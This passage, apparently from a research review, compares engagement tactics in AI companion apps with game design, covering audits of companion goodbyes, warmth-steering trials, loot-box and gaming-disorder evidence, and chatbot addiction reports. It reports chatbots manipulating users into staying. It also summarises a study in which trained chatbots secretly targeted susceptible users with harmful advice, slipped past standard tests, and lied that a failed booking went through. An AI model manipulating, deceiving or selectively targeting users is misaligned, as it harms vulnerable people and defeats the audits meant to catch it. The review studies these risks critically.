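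Zhu doesn't report how long Bside's sessions last, but many of its players never open the chat, so long conversations can't be bringing those players back. Zhu also mentions a small group who only chat and who return unusually often, so chat doesn't seem to drive people away. Each product probably attracts people who want what it does best, which was open conversation for Zo and is raising a character for Bside. Bside could test this by showing adventures first to a random half of its new players and chat first to the other half, then comparing how many return a week later.

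## Randomised experiments by researchers

Unlike companies, academic researchers can choose what to vary without worrying about revenue. But most of their participants are paid to talk to a chatbot they didn't pick, so these experiments are better at showing that a design can affect people than how much it affects the users of a particular app.

### Goodbyes sent to six apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companions do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with two newer AI companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

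The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read each companion's reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
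| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast. With Flourish included, the share across all 1,200 replies was 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but one app isn't enough evidence that a focus on wellness is the reason.

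The most common type of manipulative reply, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Some readers wouldn't call this manipulation, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" Without those replies, about a quarter of the five apps' responses would still count as manipulative, including claims that the companion would suffer, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played attempts to physically hold the user back.

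Chai's low figure is a little surprising, because its 2023 training method scored the last replies in a conversation as failures, which could have taught a chatbot to resist goodbyes. The company may have changed its training since. The researchers also accessed Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app.

### What happened after the goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether such replies work. The final samples total nearly 3,500 US adults, slightly more than the 3,300 given in the paper's abstract.

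In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

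| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

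The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the messages column. The increase from 0.23 to 3.60 messages is more than 14 times the baseline, but the baseline is close to zero. At least three-quarters of people who got the neutral farewell sent nothing more. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

Part of that effect follows directly from the wording. Jessie promised to say one more thing without saying it, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to write back, whereas the neutral farewell, "Goodbye and take care," closed the conversation. A friendly question such as "What are you doing later?" would have been a fairer comparison because it also invites an answer. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase came from manipulation and how much from leaving the conversation open.

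People's reasons for staying depended on the reply. Those who got the "one more thing" hook reported more curiosity, which statistically accounted for part of their extra time and messages. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not for extra time, which is consistent with short retorts such as "You can't stop me." Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued. In these, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, so many of the extra messages were attempts to end the conversation.

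In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship. Guilt might matter more for someone who has talked to the same character for a year, but these experiments couldn't test that.

Three of the five replies raised people's intent to quit: the one describing a grabbed arm, the claim to exist solely for the user, and the complaint about not getting an answer. The curiosity hook did not raise it. If real users respond like these readers, an operator that watches both engagement and complaints would drop the clingy replies and keep the hook. But the ratings came from people imagining an app they had never used, and the researchers didn't follow anyone to see who quit.

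The experiments are good evidence of an effect on engagement over a few minutes. They did not measure loneliness, lost sleep or any other harm, although delaying someone who has said they want to leave is objectionable even if it takes only a minute of their time. They also did not test a reward schedule. The hook resembles a cliffhanger, which both games and television serials use, and the other replies are closer to the dark patterns that websites use to discourage cancellation.

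### Adjusting how much a companion seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. The chatbot did this by expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own, sharing things about itself and showing interest in the user.

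Instructions to the model would have been a poor way to control this, because participants could ask the chatbot to act differently. Instead, the researchers changed its activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a list of numbers v that made relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one layer of the model and less likely when subtracted. If a stands for the normal activations, the altered ones are

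a′ = a + λv

The multiplier λ sets how warm or cold the model is. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it is very warm and sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In tests, even at the stronger settings of ±1.5, the steered model barely changed its style when asked to, while models that had only been given instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each person one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated UK policy. The researchers also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants completed the trial. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later.

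The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. Most outcomes use a scale from 0 to 100, and the health outcomes are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
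| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not statistically significant |

Kirk and colleagues found that appeal rose with the dose of warmth and then fell. They fitted the curve β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³ to the ratings, with β₁ positive and the other two coefficients negative. Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5. The trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be some way to either side. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28. An operator that kept increasing warmth to raise engagement would eventually make its model less appealing.

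### Liking less and wanting more

In the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points, as ratings of the warmer models had fallen and ratings of the colder ones had risen. This is roughly what the prediction-error account of learning would predict once people have come to expect warmth.

Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose instead, by about two points a week on average and somewhat faster with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" an experience and "wanting" more of it, which psychologists also find in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, with liking falling while distress rose. It was about four percentage points more common among people who had a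 relationship-seeking model than among those who had a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person in every 23. Between people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics and those who had neither, the difference was about nine points, or one extra person in every 11.

Participants counted towards the 23% if their liking fell and their distress rose, however slightly, so the figure doesn't mean that 23% became dependent. The distress measure was a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine and a source of income as well as the chatbot. That shouldn't affect the comparison between doses, but it makes the overall rise hard to interpret.

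A behavioural test at the end of the experiment gave a less clear result. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44% said goodbye, most often to moderately warm models. But many also said goodbye to the coldest model, and the average goodbye rates for warm and cold models did not differ significantly.

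The finding on wellbeing is firmer, as the warmer models had neither helped nor harmed people's emotional health after a month, with a margin of error of only 0.05 SD either way. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The gap was 0.06 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy debates helped people somewhat and the emotional conversations had no effect, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

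Attachment grew during the trial even though all the participants knew they were talking to an AI, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone would prevent it.

The trial provides little evidence about engagement because participants had to talk on a fixed timetable. The researchers varied the strength of a companion's warmth, which was present throughout, but not when it appeared or what the user had to do to get it, so the trial did not test a game technique. The result also cannot be attributed to warmth alone, because some of what participants liked may have been flattery. Across a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score for sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89%.

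### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also compared versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of AI.

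Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this correlation could reflect causation in either direction. The trial also had no group that didn't use chatbots, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT helped or harmed participants overall.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared people who talked daily to a companion chatbot for 21 days with people who played word games instead. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

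*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also compared how well a companion and a word game held people's interest. Four weeks after the trial ended, 40 of 65 word-game players (62%) said they had kept playing, compared with 14 of 65 chatbot users (22%) who said they had kept chatting. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It counts against the idea that companions are habit-forming for nearly everyone who tries them, but the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. The trial compared a game with a conversation, so it can't show what adding scores or streaks to the conversation would do.

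*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments on whether talking to an AI about feelings makes people choose an AI again. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then were randomly assigned to one of the two for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

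Most of the gap seems to come from people finding a human stranger less judgmental than they had feared, rather than from five minutes with an AI drawing people away from human company. Going by the group sizes in the paper, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in the group assigned to a person. In the group assigned to the AI, about 68% had preferred an AI beforehand, and the chat barely changed that share. The AI still made some difference, since participants rated it as more supportive after the chat than before.

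Shi and colleagues also analysed the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Over 28 days, participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations turned personal. This is more worrying than the five-minute result, because it lasted longer and "a human" could include friends. But the shift was in stated preferences, and doesn't show that participants saw less of their friends. Neither study tested a game technique.

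### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Average effects can hide harm to a few people, especially if a chatbot treats them differently from everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how ordinary training could produce such a chatbot. The researchers used simulated users because letting a model learn to manipulate real ones would have been unethical.

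A language model simulated the users and gave positive or negative feedback on the chatbot's replies. The researchers used this feedback to train the chatbot, then repeated the process with the updated model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. At first, every simulated user gave positive feedback for encouragement, and within a few rounds a chatbot that had started out safe was encouraging them.

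In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. A chatbot that gave everyone sound advice could please at most 98% of users, but one that could tell the two groups apart could please them all. The model learned to do this from cues in users' descriptions of themselves. It encouraged the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else.

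Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language could not distinguish this model from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes made the behaviour subtler. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the unfiltered chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through, while the filtered one learned to talk the user out of the trip.

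The results are a poor basis for a forecast. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, and in the main experiments described them as gullible or over-dependent, although the targeting also appeared without such descriptions. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The models were small and dated from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters, though a more capable model would presumably be better at spotting susceptible people. The feedback was users' approval, not time spent or return visits.

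Still, this is the closest experimental match to the earlier worry that a system built to reduce churn would flatter the users most likely to leave. The chatbot's behaviour resembles difficulty adjustment in games because it changes to suit each user. No real person was harmed, so the experiment shows how harm could arise but not how often it does. Because the chatbot treats users differently, an auditor who plays one ordinary user in each app could miss the worst behaviour. Auditors would need accounts that differ in how lonely, trusting or dependent the user appears to be.

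### Rare rewards and the timing of rewards

Experiments on loot boxes test a game technique directly. *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses* describes two experiments in which video game players opened boxes containing items of different rarity. In the first, players found rarer items more valuable, exciting and pleasant, and felt a stronger urge to open another box. They found boxes with the most common items the least pleasant.

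The second experiment also measured how much players sweated, how hard they pressed, and how long they paused after each box. The researchers expected longer pauses after rarer items, as a sign that those items were more rewarding. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons paused on large fixed ratios for a different reason.

Rare items could plausibly lead to overspending, because winning one makes players want to open more boxes instead of satisfying them. But people who report an urge in a laboratory may not go on to buy anything, and the experiments did not measure debt or gambling problems. They also compared different results of the same kind of draw, so they don't show whether chance itself increases spending. To test that, researchers would have to let some players buy the same items at a known price and see whether they spent less.

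These results should apply better to Linky's card draws than to its conversations. An unusually funny or tender reply might affect the user much as a rare card does, but the user hasn't paid for it and has no list of rarities to compare it with.

No known published trial has varied the timing of rewards in an AI companion. The claim that companions hook people with unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, therefore rests on theory and on research into other products.

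The slot-machine comparison would not be especially difficult to test in a trial. Researchers could first ask users which replies they enjoyed most, to establish what counts as a reward. They could then give two groups the same number of those replies, one group after every tenth message and the other after an unpredictable number of messages averaging ten. If the comparison is right, the second group should send more messages and carry on for longer once the special replies stop. With 1,000 people in each group, about as many as in the two halves of Kirk and colleagues' trial, the researchers could expect to detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

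## Surveys and play records on compulsive gaming

Most evidence on compulsive use comes from surveys, because experiments rarely last long enough to show whether people lose control of a habit, and researchers can't ethically try to cause this. Researchers have surveyed video game players for much longer than they have surveyed users of AI companions, and in a few cases they have also obtained records of what players did and spent.

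### Gaming disorder and its critics

The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises gaming disorder in the ICD-11, the current edition of its classification of diseases. A person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other activities, and keeps playing despite negative consequences. The pattern normally has to last at least a year and cause significant distress or impairment. The criteria don't include hours of play.

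DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, lists "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further study. A person needs to meet five of its nine criteria, which include preoccupation with games, withdrawal symptoms, deceiving others about time spent playing, and playing to relieve a bad mood.

Silicon Republic reports that the games industry strongly criticised the WHO after its 194 member states adopted the new classification, which took effect on 1 January 2022. The Entertainment Software Association, a US trade body, said the diagnosis "recklessly trivializes real mental health issues", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO makes gaming disorder diagnosis official*. The industry has an interest in opposing the diagnosis, but some researchers also worry that it treats enthusiasm as an illness, or depression as a problem with games. De Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026),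 in *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, cite a study in which 62% of people over the DSM-5 threshold also met the criteria for depression.

Defenders of the diagnosis can point to its requirement of distress or impairment, which should exclude people who play a great deal without harm. De Ternay and colleagues add that clinicians in specialised services generally say they can identify the disorder. Depression often comes first, but that doesn't rule out a separate disorder, since people who start drinking because they are depressed may still need help to stop. Critics have a stronger case against surveys, which count cases without a clinician meeting the person.

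### How common it is

Individual studies' estimates of the prevalence of internet gaming disorder range from 0.7% to 27.5%. Poon, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder*, collected nine meta-analyses and found a median of 6.2%. The meta-analyses overlap in what they cover, and their median is not a measurement of any population. Another review, *Meta-Analysis of Internet Gaming Disorder Prevalence*, cites a worldwide estimate of about 3% that fell to about 2% when the researchers kept only studies with stricter sampling.

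| What changes | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers or the general population | 8.2% | 3.1% | Poon and colleagues |
| DSM-5 tools or a short questionnaire, the IGDS9-SF | 6.5% | 4.5% | Poon and colleagues |
| All studies or stricter sampling only | 3.05% | 1.96% | Cited in *Meta-Analysis of Internet Gaming Disorder Prevalence* |
| DSM-5 or ICD-11 criteria, same people | 3.8% | 2.5% | De Ternay and colleagues |

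The last row is the cleanest comparison because the same people answered both sets of questions. De Ternay and colleagues surveyed 2,620 young men at a Swiss army recruitment centre, where attendance is compulsory, and 96% of those they asked took part. Ninety-five men met the DSM-5 criteria and 63 met the ICD-11 criteria, but only 30 met both. If the ICD-11 criteria were simply stricter, nearly all of the 63 would also have met the DSM-5 criteria, except perhaps a few who may have skipped some of the DSM-5 questions. The two sets of criteria evidently identify different people, as well as different numbers of people. The survey counted men who met the three ICD-11 criteria without separately requiring significant distress or impairment.

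Even a good questionnaire will usually overestimate how common a rare condition is. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have gaming disorder, and a questionnaire detects 18 of them but also flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29 people. The measured rate is then 4.7%, more than twice the true rate of 2%, and most of the people flagged don't have the disorder. According to a review of 320 studies, summarised in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (2026), none of the existing questionnaires is a gold standard.

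Self-selection can inflate the estimate even if the questionnaire is perfectly accurate. Suppose researchers advertise a survey about problem gaming to 10,000 gamers, 200 of whom have the disorder. If 30% of those 200 answer, but only 10% of everyone else, the researchers get 60 people with the disorder and 980 without it, a rate of 5.8% instead of the true 2%. Weighting the answers doesn't fully solve this. *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* (Wardle and Zendle, 2021) weighted an online survey of 3,549 people to match the age, sex and regional profile of Great Britain, but those weights don't correct for people being more likely to answer if the subject interests them.

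For the general population, 2 to 3% is therefore probably a better estimate than 6%, and the share a clinician would diagnose may be even lower.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Loot boxes have the most survey evidence of any game feature. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The strength of the link was 0.054 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), compared with 0.004 for other in-game purchases. The difference suggests that the element of chance in loot boxes matters, not just a willingness to spend money on games.

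Their replication, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), found a link of almost the same size, 0.051, among 1,172 people.

| Gambling category | People | Average loot box spending in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 596 | $11.14 |
| Low risk | 313 | $21.87 |
| Moderate risk | 56 | $27.55 |
| Problem gambler | 207 | $38.24 |

Problem gamblers made up 18% of this sample and, going by these averages, accounted for about 35% of its loot box spending. Neither figure should be applied to gamers in general, because the sample had an unusually high share of problem gamblers and at least one person reported spending $2,300, a tenth of the sample's total. However, the main test ranked people by spending instead of comparing dollar amounts, so a few huge sums can't explain the link between problem gambling and loot box spending.

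Later reviews agree fairly well on the size of the link between loot box spending and problem gambling symptoms. Garea, Drummond and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, combined 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26. A second review, *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), found 0.27. If spending and symptoms both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that 58% of the people in the top half for spending were also in the top half for symptoms, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Real spending is much more lopsided, so the 58% figure is only a guide to how modest the link is.

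The results in Garea and colleagues' analysis differed far more than chance would produce, so the average may not describe any one group well. Among people aged 16 to 18, *Adolescents and loot boxes* found a link of 0.120, more than twice as strong as in the first survey of gamers. For excessive gaming rather than gambling, the two reviews give average correlations of 0.25 and 0.40.

The link between problem gambling and spending on loot boxes may not be specific to video games. In *Card pack and loot box spending are both positively correlated with problem gambling*, Xiao, Zendle and colleagues (2025) also found it for packs of collectible cards. Garea and colleagues had cited earlier work that found no such link for collectible card games. If the newer result is right, people with gambling problems tend to spend more on products with random contents in general, including some that toy shops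 have sold for decades.

### Does buying loot boxes lead to gambling?

Buying loot boxes might lead people to start gambling, or people who already gamble might find loot boxes attractive. A trait such as impulsivity might also lead people to do both. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have followed non-gamblers over time.

Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes to gambling*, tried to repeat Brooks and Clark's earlier finding that young adults who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. Spending on items with known contents had made no difference in the earlier study. The replication began with 83 gamers in British Columbia who said they didn't currently gamble. Fifty-four answered again after six months, and seven of those had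 started gambling.

Only seven of the 83 people started gambling, too few for a standard test. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting to gamble, but the uncertainty ranged from 10% lower to 120% higher. Palmer and colleagues then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with a prior expectation, in this case taken from the earlier study. This gave 27% higher odds, with a range of 7% to 50%. Most of the added precision comes from the earlier study, so the result is closer to a pooled estimate than to independent confirmation. Of the 83, 35 had gambled at some point in their lives, so some of the seven may have been returning to gambling.

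Their other main result was firmer. Loot box spending predicted how much people later spent on gambling, even in the standard analysis.

The wider evidence is stronger for teenagers than for adults. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* reviews five studies that followed adolescents. All five found that early exposure to things like loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Two of the four studies of adults found a similar link. Two studies tested both whether gaming led to gambling and whether gambling led to gaming, and found evidence only for the first.

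Buying loot boxes before starting to gamble doesn't prove that the loot boxes caused the gambling. An impulsive 17-year-old may buy loot boxes because casinos won't let them in, then gamble at 19 out of the same impulsiveness. Only an experiment could rule this out, and the laboratory studies of loot boxes have measured urges over a few minutes.

The removal of loot boxes from *Heroes of the Storm*, an online battle game, came closer to an experiment. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed from a game* (Zendle, 2019) found that problem gamblers spent less in the game afterwards. If they simply overspent on everything, they should have spent the money on other things the game sold. The result was no longer statistically significant under one of the corrections for multiple tests, so it is suggestive at best. It fits the view that chance purchases draw extra money from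 people who already have a gambling problem. That view has more support than the claim that loot boxes create problem gamblers and, if correct, would be reason enough for concern.

### Who provides the revenue

Game companies call their biggest spenders "whales", a term from the casino business. The best evidence on how much they spend comes from purchase records, since people remember their spending badly. In *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed $4.7 billion of purchases by 69 million players of 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. Spenders paid roughly similar amounts in one group of games, but in the most top-heavy group, the top 1% of spenders provided about 38% of the revenue. The top 1% in the most extreme game spent an average of $66,285 each, or about $106 a day.

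The records don't include players' incomes or health, so researchers need surveys to learn whether the whales were rich, ill or neither. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021), by Close, Spicer and colleagues, pooled answers from 7,767 people who bought loot boxes. The top 5%, who spent over $100 a month, provided half of the revenue. Spending had a correlation of 0.34 with problem gambling but only 0.02 with self-reported earnings, so the big spenders did not appear to be richer than other buyers.

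Most heavy spenders may have no gambling problem. Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy spenders in digital games*, surveyed Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the past year. About a tenth of these spenders (85 pupils) accounted for 61% of the spending. Twelve of the 85 (14%) screened positive for gaming disorder, compared with 4% of the other spenders. Only 24 of the 85 had gambled for money in the past year and answered the questions about it, so at most 28% can have screened positive for gambling disorder.

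Pupils who screened positive for gambling disorder made up 3.9% of the spenders and 14.7% of the spending, but one person could have changed the second figure a great deal. The largest total among the heavy spenders was €12,000, almost 9% of the €138,952 that the whole sample reported.

Survey results differ on whether high spending goes with distress. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* found average wellbeing scores of 46.1 among players who bought loot boxes and 45.8 among those who didn't, a trivial difference. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress when normalized to disposable income* reanalysed that study's data along with another survey's, and found a link with distress when spending was measured against what people could afford. That makes sense, since spending $100 a month can leave someone on a low income short of money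 for bills but barely affect someone who earns more.

### Time played and wellbeing

People also estimate their playing time badly, which weakens most older research on whether games make them unhappy. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski avoided this problem by matching players' survey answers with logs from Electronic Arts and Nintendo. In both games, *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, people who played more reported slightly higher wellbeing, though this may be because happier people had more time or energy to play.

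In a larger study that followed people over time, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) combined six weeks of logs from seven publishers, covering 38,935 players, with three rounds of questions about how the players felt. They found little or no evidence that time spent playing raised or lowered wellbeing. People's reasons for playing seemed to matter more than how long they played.

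This is good evidence that an extra hour of gaming doesn't harm the typical player, but much weaker evidence about the few who play compulsively. If 2% of players lost half a standard deviation of wellbeing and nobody else was affected, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which even a study this large could easily miss. The players also volunteered to answer questions, and people whose gaming seriously disrupts their lives may be less likely to volunteer.

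Outside researchers can get fairly good data without a publisher's help. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* describes using the screen-time function on players' own phones, because companies are often reluctant to share their records. The same method would work for companion apps, although it can't separate time spent talking to the character from time spent dressing it up.

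### Flow, daily rewards and other features

People who experience more flow tend to report more symptoms of gaming disorder. Footitt, Christofi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaming Disorder*, sorted gamers into five groups by their experience of flow and found more disordered gaming in the high-flow groups. Losing track of time was crucial in distinguishing the groups. Burleigh, Footitt and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing in the net of disordered gaming*, found only weak links between disordered gaming and the enjoyment part of flow. If both results hold up, losing track of time is a better warning sign of disordered gaming than enjoyment is.

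*Inconsistent Bodily Feedback* (2025) suggests that time distortion could contribute directly to compulsive gaming, since people who underestimate how long they have been playing tend to play longer than they meant to. There is also a little longitudinal evidence. *Assessing Online Flow Across Cultures* cites a study of adolescents in which flow remained a risk factor for internet addiction between the ages of 16 and 18.

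Part of the link may come from the questionnaires. Someone who reports on a flow survey that they lose track of time will probably report on a disorder survey that they have trouble controlling how long they play, because the two questions are partly about the same thing. The Risky Loot Box Index, which Palmer and colleagues used, has a similar flaw. One of its five questions is whether people play for longer than they intend in order to earn loot boxes, so the answers would correlate with problem gaming even if loot boxes had no effect on it.

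The evidence on daily rewards is very limited. Meschik and colleagues cite research in which players compared collecting them to work but kept doing it. This resembles the split between liking and wanting that Kirk and colleagues found with warm chatbots. However, people can keep doing a chore, such as brushing their teeth, without it being a compulsion. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of a daily reward using surveys, because games that have one often have levels, streaks and a shop too.

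The evidence that reward frequency matters is somewhat better. Meschik and colleagues cite systematic reviews that identify this frequency as a key factor linking in-game purchases to problem gaming and gambling. A three-second card draw that users can repeat immediately should therefore be riskier than one they can make only once a week, even if the odds are the same.

### Expectations for companions

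The loot box findings should apply most directly to companion apps that sell chance draws, such as Linky. Buying a draw is the same as buying a loot box, so people with gambling problems will probably spend more on draws than other users do. There is no similar reason to expect these users to spend more on a flat subscription or to send more messages.

An app's pricing also limits how much it can depend on its highest-spending users. If 1,000 users each pay $10 a month, the top 1% provide 1% of the revenue, however attached they are. If the app adds card draws and ten users spend $600 a month on them, those ten provide 38% of the revenue, about the same share as in the most top-heavy group of mobile games. An operator can calculate this share from its payment records, and a regulator could request it without seeing any conversations.

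Playing time predicts wellbeing poorly in games, so Character.AI's average of two hours a day is not evidence of harm by itself. But a companion may take the place of a friend in a way that *Plants vs. Zombies* does not, and only records from companion apps can show whether hours matter more there. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to collect such records. The study's 11,080 participants played a special version of *PowerWash Simulator* that logged their play and asked them how they felt as they went along. A companion app should ask this outside the conversation, because users might not want to tell the character that it makes them miserable.

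A gaming or gambling questionnaire needs new validation if researchers swap in the word "chatbot", as they will be tempted to do. A commentary on *Prediction of problem gambling by demographics, gaming behavior and psychological correlates* describes this problem in research on gacha games. Tang and colleagues had altered a problem gambling scale to ask about gacha draws and reported the results as "problem gambling", although they had measured something new that nobody had validated.

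Some of the DSM-5 criteria for gaming would fit AI companions especially poorly. One is gaming to relieve a bad mood, but many people talk to a companion for that reason, so the criterion would count ordinary users as showing a symptom. Another is hiding the habit from family, which may reflect embarrassment about having an AI girlfriend more than loss of control. The ICD-11 criteria should fit better, because a person can lose control of talking to a chatbot, neglect other things for it and continue despite the harm.

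## Surveys, interviews and court cases on companion dependence

Some people describe themselves as addicted to chatbots, many of them on Reddit's public discussion forums. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues searched 14 of these forums for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025. They kept 334 of 794 candidates, selecting for people who described their own addictive use.

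### Three types of chatbot addiction

The largest group, with 125 entries, was escapist role-play. These users became absorbed in fictional worlds they built with chatbots, often with several characters, and came to prefer those worlds to ordinary life. In 86 entries, which the researchers call pseudosocial companionship, users grew attached to a chatbot as if it were a real friend or partner. Another 13 described an "epistemic rabbit hole", in which users compulsively asked question after question and told themselves this was productive. The other 110 entries had no clear type.

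Role-players mostly blamed customisation (22 entries) and the ability to run many chats at once (6). Companion users blamed the chatbot's constant agreement (13) and its pretence of having feelings (11). Many in both groups also had an existing problem that the chatbot seemed to reinforce. This was maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life) in 22 role-play entries and loneliness in 23 companion entries.

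Shen and colleagues don't link any of the three types to levels, streaks or daily rewards. In all three, users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which is closer to continuous reinforcement than to a slot machine's unpredictable rewards, though one user did blame the endless variety of new responses. The absence of game features is only weak evidence that they don't contribute to dependence, because people don't always know what keeps them using an app, and many of the quoted posts concern Character.AI or ChatGPT rather than an app like Linky that sells card draws.

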